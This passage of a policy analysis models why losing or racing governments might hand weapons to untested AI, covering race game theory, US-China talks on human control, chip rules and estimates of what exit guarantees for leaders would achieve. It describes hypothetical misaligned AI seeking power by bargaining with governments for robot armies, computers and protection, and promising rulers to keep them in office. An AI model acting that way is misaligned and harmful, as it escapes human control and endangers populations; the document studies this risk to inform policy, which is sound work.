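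Shulman accepted that a government would have trouble trusting such a partner. He suggested that the AI could start by providing immediate benefits that the government could check. A government that refused would also have to worry that the leading powers would pull further ahead, or that some other country would take the deal.

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a Faustian bargain. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but that the AI would have plenty of arguments. For example, it could say that it would give up very little by treating its human partners well.

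Patel's objection is convincing when a government knows that the AI is hostile. The benefits Shulman describes would prove that the AI was competent, but a working missile design is no evidence of what the AI will do once it controls the factory. A government that only had doubts about its own system might more easily make the mistake of connecting it to weapons or infrastructure before testing was finished, because it feared that a rival was about to do the same.

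### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of race between several teams that can each give up some safety to finish sooner. The first to finish wins, and the less careful the winner has been, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It can also grow when the teams know more about each other's progress.

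The finance researcher David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the end of a race between two states. Each could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Tan calls the state that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. With probability π the leader's system is aligned and creates a benefit V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that costs each state D. The leader also pays I to deploy. On average, the leader gets

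(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. If S is less than half, leading is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, V is 20, D is 100, I is 5 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is worth −9 and following is worth −20. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, which would leave each at zero, but each prefers a loss of 9 to a loss of 20. If the disaster were ten times worse, the values would be −189 and −200, and leading would still be better by 11.

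Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which a state deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying. In this example the region runs from 6.25 to 31.25. With a disaster ten times worse, its upper end rises to about 256, so a greater danger widens the region. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives, so striking first becomes less attractive as nuclear war becomes more destructive. In the AI race, waiting gives a state no protection from someone else's disaster.

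Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning an accident bad enough to frighten governments but not to destroy them, would not change whether states deploy, though many people expect it would. In the model, such an accident would only raise states' estimate of D, and the decision to deploy does not depend on D.

### What the result depends on

The disaster drops out of the comparison only because Tan assumes that the rival is certain to deploy if a state waits. Let r be the chance that the rival goes ahead. If neither state deploys, both get zero. When the follower's share is zero, a state then deploys only if

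πV − I > (1 − r)(1 − π)D.

With the original numbers, the state deploys if it estimates r at above 45%. If the disaster is ten times worse, it deploys only if it estimates r at above 94.5%. A worse disaster therefore does deter a state that thinks its rival might hold back.

This may explain why other researchers have reached more hopeful results. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI would be greater than the advantage of going first. He says they model states deciding whether to start a race, while he models a race already under way.

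Tan's basic model also gives both states' systems the same chance of being aligned. A state that is behind has less time to test its system, which may well be riskier as a result. The table shows how this and other changes affect the decision in the example.

| Change to the example | Value of deploying first | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | −20 | Deploy |
| Disaster ten times worse | −189 | −200 | Deploy |
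| Rival has a 40% chance of deploying | −9 | −8 | Wait |
| Own system 70% likely to be aligned, rival's 80% | −21 | −20 | Wait |
| Same, and domination by the rival costs a further 20 | −21 | −36 | Deploy |
| Follower gets 35% of the benefit | −14.6 | −14.4 | Wait |

A state that believes its own system is ten percentage points riskier than its rival's does better to wait. If the disaster is ten times worse, a difference of just over one point is enough to make waiting better. So the model does not predict that a state will use AI it trusts less than its rival's, unless the state has another reason to.

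One such reason is fear of being ruled by the winner. Tan's follower ends up with nothing, but a government may regard being ruled by a rival as much worse than nothing. In a passage that a later paper quotes, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

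Overconfidence is another reason. Tan shows that a state which thinks its own system is the safer one has an extra motive to lead, the "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference in π. The worse the possible disaster, the sooner such a state deploys, because it thinks it is protecting the world from a careless rival. Both sides can believe their own system is safer, but at least one must be wrong. A government that is behind is unlikely to hear from its own engineers that their system is the more dangerous one, especially if they work for a dictator who has demanded results.

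### Does China think it is in a race?

Tan treats the recent acceleration of AI work in the United States and China as an example of his model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a race between the two countries has begun, though they think one would be extremely dangerous. Either country could lose it. It could also start a war, because it would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and make the balance of power much harder to judge. People could also lose control of AI altogether, since a race would take time and money from safety research and discourage the two countries from cooperating on it.

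Their comment on nuclear weapons comes closest to the worry about desperate states. They write that automated launch decisions "might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground" and cite the Soviet retaliation system as a precedent.

Rendall and colleagues point out that neither China nor the United States has the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In public at least, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who blames American companies and officials for almost all the talk of a Chinese race. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if enough people insist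 that it already is.

Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government with a secret programme would want to look uninterested. The article also appeared in October 2026, a month before the United States tightened its chip rules. Still, the article makes it hard to accept Tan's assumption that the rival is certain to deploy.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), written a year earlier by two of the same authors, presents the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing also increases the danger to the winner, and that winning may not bring control over everyone else. If those objections lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to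 below 3, a country does best to hold back when its rival holds back. It still does best to race when its rival races, so it is very important for each side to know what the other is doing.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Much depends on whether AI can give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of all the others. Some analysts fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies the general model of decline, has argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods. Others expect espionage to remove any advantage before it becomes decisive.

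Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar point about commercial AI, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If second place is that close to first, a state does not need to gamble on AI it does not trust to avoid it. But his figures describe an earlier period, when Chinese developers had easier access to American chips and models. A lead of a few months could also matter far more if AI systems were doing most of the research on their successors. And governments act on their beliefs, even mistaken ones. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

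Rulers also don't want to be overthrown by a machine. Shulman himself said that the major powers would all like AI not to destroy civilisation and overthrow every human government. Dictators have particular reason to be careful, because many of them divide their armies and police forces so that no single commander can seize power. An AI system that ran all of those forces would remove that protection.

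But the same fear of a coup can make AI more attractive. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and officers sometimes plot against their leader. A dictator might prefer automated guards and censors that seem unable to disobey or plot, and gradually give them more power without ever deciding to put a machine in charge. A ruler who already expects to die also has little to fear from AI.

Shulman expected countries to show less restraint as the gap between them narrowed. A country that is a year or two ahead has time to hold off on building robot forces that might turn on it. If its rivals are close behind, it may decide that it can no longer wait. A leading country that fears losing its lead may therefore be as tempted to take the risk as one already behind.

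### Pledges and talks about human control

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use them. Russia, which inherited the Soviet retaliation system, joined neither statement. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule.

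These pledges also cover only the decision to launch. An AI system that interpreted the warning data and ranked the options could still strongly influence that decision. A person with four minutes to decide might simply approve its first recommendation, and no outsider could tell how much thought had gone into the approval.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that competition over AI would not affect this understanding. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the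 understanding will work.

The two leaders were further apart on AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. They had disagreed in much the same way at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed at that meeting to set up a channel for talking about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

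An understanding of this kind is easy to keep in peacetime, and neither country could check whether the other was keeping it. A government losing a war would have much stronger reasons to break it. Still, the talks suggest that neither leader is eager to give AI control of his army. The new channel could also help one side explain an accident quickly in a crisis.

### The pressure of American chip rules

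Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, which they had been doing because they could not buy them at home. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, explains that the new rules aim to stop overseas data centres from selling this computing power to companies headquartered in China. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China can still buy under licence is the H200, which is not the company's best. He said China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind.

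Chinese developers were already feeling the shortage. Lim reports that DeepSeek limited its non-paying users in November to save computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that another developer, Moonshot, usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this is expected to become twelve months or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing. American companies have also been trying to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American models. The Information reported on the combined effect under the headline *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

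China's position looks a little like Japan's in 1941, when an American oil embargo helped push it into war. But a navy uses up its oil, while the chips China already has will keep working for years, so the chip shortage slows China's progress without setting a date when it must stop. China also has nuclear weapons, so falling behind in AI would not leave it open to invasion unless AI could defeat those weapons.

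So far the evidence of distress comes from companies, and a company that expects to fall behind its competitors is very different from a government that fears for its survival. Chip limits could both reduce and increase the danger. A country with fewer chips would find it harder to build a powerful AI system or run many copies of one. But safety testing uses the same chips as training, so a developer short of computing power may do less testing. Its government would also have more reason to listen to an offer like the one Shulman imagined. The limits probably reduce the danger while China is far from desperate, but they might increase it if a war made China desperate.

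### Sabotage as an alternative

A state that is falling behind could try to stop its rival instead of trusting its own system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another this way, an arrangement they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Countries would sabotage any rival's AI project that appeared to be a bid for dominance, and because every country would expect this, none would attempt one.

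Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. But they accept that a state might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has agreed what a bid for dominance through AI would look like from outside. A country might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A leading country that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide its work and finish quickly, leaving less time for testing. Sabotage could still be less dangerous than deploying an untested system if it delayed the rival without starting a war.

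### Which governments are desperate now?

| Government | Main source of possible desperation | Access to advanced AI | Main reason not to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Ruling group that would fall together | Little of its own | Commanders want to keep power themselves |
| North Korea | Ruling group that would fall together | Little of its own | Nuclear weapons already deter invasion |
| Russia | Fear of national decline | Some, but well behind the leaders | Nuclear weapons |
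| China | Fear of falling behind in AI | Strong, but short of the best chips | Time to catch up |
| United States | Fear of losing its lead | The strongest | Its lead, for as long as it lasts |

At present the most desperate governments have the least access to advanced AI. Iran's leaders have been at war since February and have good reason to fear what would follow their fall, but they would have to get a powerful system from someone else. China and the United States could build one themselves, and neither is close to collapse. These judgements are based on public behaviour, and governments can change quickly.

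North Korea passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not mention AI, and nobody outside the country knows whether any machinery exists to carry it out. But a regime that has accepted the principle of automatic retaliation might more easily accept an AI system that seemed likely to make the threat more believable.

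Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If he meant it, he has reason to worry about how far behind Russia is. But the country's nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion.

A cause-driven leader who would give power to an AI they do not trust is harder to find. A leader who would die to protect a nation has a good reason not to risk that nation on a machine that might destroy it. Volodymyr Zelensky's cause, for example, requires Ukrainians to survive. A leader who, like Hitler, thought a defeated people deserved to perish would be more dangerous. No government with advanced AI seems to have such a leader now.

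A desperate government could download a capable AI model that its developer had made public, get one from an ally, or steal one. One of the countries leading in AI could also become desperate if it started to lose a major war. Rendall and colleagues point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. They think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Defeat over Taiwan might endanger the Communist Party's hold on China, so its leaders could fear for both their regime and their country.

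### What limits and shared benefits could change

To affect a state's fear of decline, an offer has to change what the state expects its rival to do, or how it expects to fare if it comes second. A safe exit for Xi Jinping, for example, would not slow American AI.

Verified limits on AI can lower a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will deploy. In the example above, a state deploys when it is certain that its rival will, and waits when it thinks the chance is 40%. Sharing the benefits makes coming second less frightening. If the rival is certain to deploy, the follower needs about 34% of the benefit to make waiting worthwhile. If limits reduce the chance to 70%, about 18% is enough, so each measure reduces how much of the other is needed.

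Tan suggests checking compliance with limits by monitoring chips, bringing in independent safety auditors and requiring developers to show how their systems reach decisions. If the checks showed that a rival was years from deployment, the leading state could take its time over safety. Near the end of a race, though, a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unfinished system. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with sharing.

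Tan bases his idea of sharing on the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits. He imagines a similar treaty for states. He calculates the share that would make a state wait until deployment was worthwhile for both countries together, which is about 44% in the example. As the disaster gets worse, the share rises towards half but never exceeds it.

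The commitment problem arises again here in a severe form, because a country with a decisive advantage could stop sharing and nobody could force it to keep its promise. The state that had fallen behind would therefore need some security in advance, such as its own data centres, copies of the best models or real authority within a joint project. That would make the promise easier to believe, but it would also spread dangerous systems more widely. Money alone might not satisfy a government that mainly feared being dominated.

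Tan also proposes that whoever deploys first should pay a large deposit and forfeit it if the system has no independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each state. Tan admits that nobody could raise such a sum against a worldwide catastrophe, so the idea suits smaller accidents better. The scheme also needs an authority that can hold the money, which exists for companies but hardly for great powers.

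Rendall and colleagues mention several more ambitious plans. Some, including *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) and William MacAskill's 2026 proposal for a global convention, seek limits or a worldwide halt on the most advanced AI. Others would put advanced research under a single international body, as the American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have done with atomic energy. The Soviet Union would not accept that plan because it let the United States keep its bombs until controls were in place. China might likewise object to AI limits because a freeze today would hold it in second place.

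All of these plans depend on how much inspection governments will tolerate. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips in large data centres would then no longer be enough, so an agreement that relied on it might work for only some years.

They are more hopeful about sharing safety research. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, and the United States had a similar reason to tell the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can share such research without waiting for a treaty or trusting anyone. In Tan's terms, sharing raises π for both sides, which makes a disaster less likely but does not stop a frightened state from deploying. Some safety methods also make AI more useful, so a government may hesitate to give them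 to a rival.

None of this would help Iran or North Korea much. Their leaders are not afraid of coming second in AI, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not make them any safer from attack or revolt. The treaty might still keep them from getting advanced systems and large numbers of chips, if both powers enforced it on their own companies and allies.

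## How much of the danger would exit guarantees leave in place?

No government is known to have given an AI system control over its weapons out of desperation, so any estimate of how much exit guarantees would help has to use assumed numbers. Setting them out shows which ones affect the answer. The quantity to estimate is the residual risk, the part of the danger that would remain even if exit guarantees worked as well as they could.

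### A sum over four motives

Imagine 100 future cases in which a desperate government would recklessly empower an AI if nobody offered its leader a safe exit. In each case, the main motive is the leader's fear for himself, commitment to a cause, a ruling group's fear of falling together, or fear of national decline. Let s be the share of cases with a given motive, and e the fraction of those cases that a guarantee to the leader would prevent. The residual risk, or the share of all cases that guarantees would not prevent, is the sum of s × (1 − e) over the four motives.

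| Main motive | e | Cases if all governments have equal access to AI | Prevented | Cases weighted by present access to AI | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's fear for himself | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 7.5 |
| A cause | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Group's fear of falling together | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Fear of national decline | 0 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 22.5 | 100 | 9.25 |

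All of these shares are illustrative. With the first set, guarantees leave 77.5% of the danger in place. The second set gives more weight to countries that could build a powerful AI themselves, chiefly the United States and China, whose leaders have more reason to fear falling behind than to fear prison. With that set, guarantees leave 90.75%.

The values of e are slightly better supported. The 0.5 comes from the exile record, which suggests that a believable promise of safety would persuade about half of the brutal leaders who now stay and risk prison or death to leave. Most of the others are overconfident or cannot bear to give up power. A few cause-driven leaders might accept exile in the hope of returning, and a ruling group might occasionally make peace once an obstinate leader had gone. Zero is probably a little too low for national decline, because a leader who already wants to retrench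 may need protection from his own hardliners. Raising it to 0.05 would change the totals to 24% and 12.5%.

These percentages are relative reductions in a danger whose size nobody knows. If the chance of such a decision over the next twenty years were 5%, guarantees would lower it to about 3.9% with the first set of shares and 4.5% with the second. Either reduction could be worth having if the decision might cause a worldwide disaster.

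### What research on war can say about the shares

In *The Past and Future of War*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power. He used historians' accounts and some original documents to judge why the initiators fought, and found 107 motives, since some wars had more than one. Standing, meaning a state's rank among other states, was a motive in 62 wars, security in 19, revenge in 11 and material interest in 8. He put the remaining 7 motives under "other".

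Lebow has no category for a leader's fear of punishment. He counts a war as security-driven if the initiator wanted to preserve its territory, its independence or a regime that defeat would have changed. This category combines fear of national decline with a ruling group's fear of falling from power. His "other" category includes some wars that leaders fought for domestic political reasons, but also colonial rebellions and several of Hitler's invasions.

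One could still use his count by treating standing and revenge as causes, security as fear of decline, and everything else as personal fear. With the same values of e, guarantees would then remove about 10% of the danger. But these categories match poorly, because most rulers who fought for standing expected to win and live, and a ruler can care about his country's rank without valuing it above his life.

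Still, Lebow gives some reason to think that 10% is too low a share for causes and honour. In autumn 1918, when the German government was considering an armistice, Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff argued for a last battle on German soil to uphold the country's honour. According to Lebow, they did not expect to win it. An offer of exile would not have satisfied that wish.

The mix of motives has also changed over time. Standing was a motive in 21 of 24 wars in the nineteenth century but only 17 of 31 in the twentieth, when security was a motive in 10. Even if Lebow had measured every motive perfectly, the share of wars he attributes to each motive might not apply to decisions about AI.

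In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) asks why a few wars become so much worse than the rest. Of the wars between states over the past two centuries, the 10% that were both long and intense caused 86% of all battle deaths. To test whether fear of decline explains this, he measured how far the balance of strength between the two sides had shifted in the ten years before each war. He estimates that more than a third of wars that follow a large shift last over a year, compared with about 6% of those that follow a small one. About 10% of wars after large shifts kill more than 100,000 soldiers, compared with well under 1% after small shifts.

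Weisiger's explanation is that a country fighting to prevent its own decline has little reason to stop until it has won decisively. But when a leader starts a war for private reasons, the army or the public eventually realises that the war is not in their interest and makes him settle. Weisiger argues that such wars can be long or intense but not both.

A past shift in strength is an imperfect measure of fear about the future. Britain fought the Crimean War partly because it feared that Russia would take Constantinople, which had not happened and so could not appear in the figures. Vietnam's war with Cambodia scores high, although there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The link between shifts and destructive wars is also statistically significant only after Weisiger controls for other influences, such as terrain, though it then holds in every version of the analysis he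 tried.

Lebow interprets the worst wars differently. He attributes about 90% of the casualties in great-power wars to nine conflicts that drew in most of the great powers. He argues that in six of them, the initiators wanted a short war against a weaker state and misjudged who would join in. He found no support for the theory that great wars begin when a rising power overtakes a leading one. Weisiger's results concern how wars continue after they begin, so both could be partly right. A government might enter a large war by mistake and then refuse to stop because it fears decline.

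Counting cases understates the importance of decline if decline leads to unusually destructive gambles. If each decline-driven case in the first set did three times as much harm as each of the others, guarantees would remove about 14% of the expected harm instead of 22.5%. This adjustment may not apply to AI, though, because a misaligned system that escaped human control and caused a worldwide disaster could do the same harm whether a frightened dictator or a declining great power had connected it to the weapons.

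Weisiger also tested Goemans's argument that the rulers of mixed regimes are especially reluctant to accept defeat because they expect severe punishment. He found that mixed regimes losing a war settled about as slowly as full autocracies, and both settled more slowly than democracies. This counts against the idea that mixed regimes are especially dangerous, but fear of punishment could still influence autocrats too.

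Better evidence for personal fear comes from civil wars. *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok, 2013) studied government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. It classed leaders as culpable if both their supporters and their opponents held them responsible for the war. Culpable leaders were more likely than others to face punishment if the war went badly. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and their wars more often ended in total defeat or a major victory.

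One of Prorok's examples is Jonas Savimbi, who led the UNITA rebels in Angola through several failed peace agreements. She argues that his vulnerability to punishment helped undermine those agreements. UNITA made peace about six weeks after government troops killed him in February 2002, although by then it was also close to defeat. If the typical desperate government of the future is fighting a civil war, the share attributed to personal fear may need to be higher than 40%.

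Chiozza and Goemans come closest to publishing a set of shares, in *Leaders and International Conflict*. They distinguish the risk of losing office in the ordinary way from the risk of forcible removal, which usually brings the punishments that Goemans and colleagues recorded. They also estimated how much of the variation in involvement in conflict comes from differences between leaders, between states and between international systems.

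| Source of variation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 27% | 17–33% |
| States | 24% | 15–31% |
| International systems | 14% | 3–44% |
| Everything else | 35% | 23–43% |

The 27% includes the effects of leaders' differences in ambition, temperament and experience, so it shouldn't be used as the share for personal fear. But if every leader were equally afraid of prison, fear could cause many wars without explaining any of the variation between leaders. Fear that rises and falls during one leader's time in office would mostly be counted under "everything else". The estimate suggests only that leaders matter about as much as states do, so an offer to a leader could plausibly affect some conflicts.

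Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, reaches a smaller number through a thought experiment. He suggests that nearly 10% of the wars and interventions since 1945 might not have happened if Idi Amin, Muammar Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin had never come to power, but adds that other aggressive leaders might then have risen elsewhere. Removing a leader from history is also a much bigger change than offering him a safe exit.

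Lebow found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the uses of force in the same data. An overconfident leader can fear prison and still refuse a guarantee because he does not expect to need it. The exile record already includes such leaders, so 0.5 allows for ordinary overconfidence. It would be too high if an AI made a ruler more confident than past rulers.

These studies record which states fought, why they started wars or how long they kept fighting, not what they decided about AI. A government could hand its air defences to an untested AI system in the middle of a war without starting a new war. Lebow's older study also leaves out wars with no great or rising power, and treats Iran as only a regional power. For most of the past four centuries any government could raise an army, but only a few can now build advanced AI.

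Exercises with serving or former officials might provide more relevant evidence. One group could play a losing government deciding whether to give an untested AI control of its forces, and another could make the same choice after being offered a safe exit. Players who risk nothing themselves may behave differently from a ruler who expects to be executed, but the difference between the two groups would still be some evidence about e.

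### When several motives push together

Giving each case a single main motive is convenient but unrealistic. Lebow (2013) writes in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* that motives "mix rather than blend", and in his data more than a third of the initiators who acted for security also wanted standing. A guarantee might therefore change a leader's decision even when it leaves most of his reasons in place.

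Suppose a leader feels 100 units of pressure to hand control to an AI. Of these, 65 come from fear of national decline, 15 from fear for himself, 15 from his ruling group and 5 from a cause. He will go ahead if the pressure is above 92. With the same values of e, a guarantee lowers the pressure by 9.25 units to 90.75, which prevents the handover even though more than nine tenths of the pressure remains.

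Other leaders may need more or less pressure before they take the risk. The table shows what share of decisions to take it a guarantee would prevent if the thresholds of leaders who would otherwise go ahead were spread evenly over different ranges.

| Range of thresholds | Pressure falls by 22.5 | Pressure falls by 9.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 22.5% | 9.25% |
| 60 to 100 | 56% | 23% |
| 80 to 100 | 100% | 46% |
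| 0 to 80 | 3% | 0% |

The first row gives the same totals as the simple sum. That sum greatly understates what guarantees can do if most leaders are close to their thresholds, and overstates it if most are far past them.

Many governments would probably hesitate to take a step as extreme as connecting an untested system to weapons, at least early in a crisis. Once an army is collapsing, a small reduction in pressure may no longer matter to its government. This is a reason to offer exit guarantees early, but that is also when leaders are most likely to think they can win without an AI's help or a way out.

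Mixed motives can also make guarantees less effective. Weisiger treats each cause of war as sufficient by itself, even when several are present. If a leader's fear of prison and his country's decline would each be enough to make him gamble, removing the fear won't stop him. If that is true of 10 of the 40 personal-fear cases in the first set, a guarantee would prevent half of the other 30, and the total prevented would fall from 22.5% to 17.5%.

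Motives can change during a war too. Weisiger argues that the victim of a preventive attack often decides that the attacker is aggressive by nature and that no agreement with its leaders would last. The victim may then fight until it can replace them. Leaders who began the war out of fear for their country now have reason to fear for themselves, so a guarantee of safe exit could influence them even if it would not have at the start. But an enemy that is determined to remove them is unlikely to offer one.

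### Offers to the people a leader needs

A leader so committed to a cause that he would refuse any offer still needs people to carry out his orders. Several of Hitler's subordinates wanted to survive the war and tried to negotiate behind his back. Exit guarantees for engineers and officers might similarly prevent a leader from handing control to an AI, even if he never changed his mind.

If such promises raised e for cause-driven leaders from 0.05 to 0.4, the totals would rise only to 26% and 11%, because these leaders are a small part of the danger in both sets. If the promises also weakened ruling groups, raising e for groups from 0.1 to 0.4, the totals would rise to 32% and 15.5%. That may be optimistic, since group guarantees are so hard to believe.

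The people who can connect an AI to a country's weapons may be few enough for exit guarantees to cover. A host country could take in fifty engineers and their families, but never an entire officer corps. The guarantee would have to exclude anyone who helped hand over control, so that no one could obey the order and still claim refuge.

Each person's choice also matters more when fewer people are needed. Suppose three administrators must all cooperate, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 27%. If a guarantee raises each person's chance of refusing to 30%, the chance that at least one refuses rises to about 66%. With twenty people, it would be about 88% even without a guarantee. An AI that needs fewer people to run it therefore removes much of the protection that earlier rulers' staffs provided, and makes it more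 worthwhile to offer guarantees to those who remain.

However, a ruler may be able to replace or shoot a person who refuses. If the ruler learns that his enemies are trying to win over his engineers and generals, he also has another reason to prefer machines that seem impossible to bribe. An open campaign to encourage defections could then hasten the decision it was meant to stop. Quiet offers carry less of this danger, but they are harder to believe and reach fewer people.

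### If weak regimes can get powerful AI

The second set of shares assumes that governments without advanced AI will stay without it. Developers could undermine this assumption by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A misaligned AI could also offer itself to a weak regime in return for computers and protection, as Shulman imagined. If the shares are halfway between the two sets, guarantees would remove about 16% of the danger.

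An AI looking for a partner might concentrate on the weakest regimes. To represent this, suppose the shares are 45% personal fear, 10% causes, 35% ruling groups and 10% national decline. Guarantees would then remove 26.5% of the danger. This is only slightly more than with the first set of shares, because many weak regimes are also shared-fate regimes. In Iran, for example, the commanders of the Revolutionary Guards would have much the same reasons to accept help after their leader had left.

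Easier access would probably also increase the total danger. If it doubled the number of cases from 100 to 200, guarantees would prevent 53 and leave 147. That is more than the 91 or so left under the second set, even though guarantees would prevent a larger percentage.

An AI that wanted a ruler's cooperation could also compete with the exit offer. Exile requires him to give up power, while the AI could promise to keep him in office and claim a chance of success above 40%, the level at which even a fully trusted guarantee fails. If this competition lowered e for personal fear from 0.5 to 0.3, guarantees would remove only 17.5% of the danger in the weak-regime example. Open-weight models that make no offers would not have this effect, but an adviser or salesman might make similar promises on their behalf.

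A country might still lack the computers to run many copies of a downloaded model, or the engineers to connect them to its forces. The second set of shares therefore describes the present reasonably well, but it could quickly become inaccurate if capable models needed less hardware.

### Which results hold up

In the simple sum, the total reduction is a weighted average of the values of e, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. With e at 0.5 for personal fear and lower for everything else, guarantees could remove at most half of the danger, even if every case came from a leader's fear for himself. To remove more than half, they would have to work much better than the exile record suggests. If e for personal fear were 0.8, for example, that fear would still have to account for about 60% of the cases.

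Tipping is the main threat to the conclusion that most of the danger would remain. With the first set of shares, guarantees could prevent more than half of the decisions if all the leaders had thresholds between 55 and 100. With the second set, the thresholds would have to be within about 18 units of the top. Leaders in such different situations seem unlikely to all be so close to changing their minds, so the conclusion is fairly safe for today's distribution of AI, but less safe for a world in which frightened dictators have easy access to it.

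Two other results hold in every version of the calculation. Guarantees reduce the danger less when more of it comes from national decline. They also reduce it only if the offer lapses once a leader hands control to an AI, since an offer that stayed open could make e negative.

The percentages differ across the three cases, and the motive behind the largest share of the remaining danger is not the same in all of them. Fear of national decline accounts for 39% of that danger in the first set and 72% in the second, but only 14% in the weak-regime example, where ruling groups account for 43%. Limits on a rival's AI would address the largest remaining part of the danger in the first two cases, but in the third, protecting the people around the leader would matter more.
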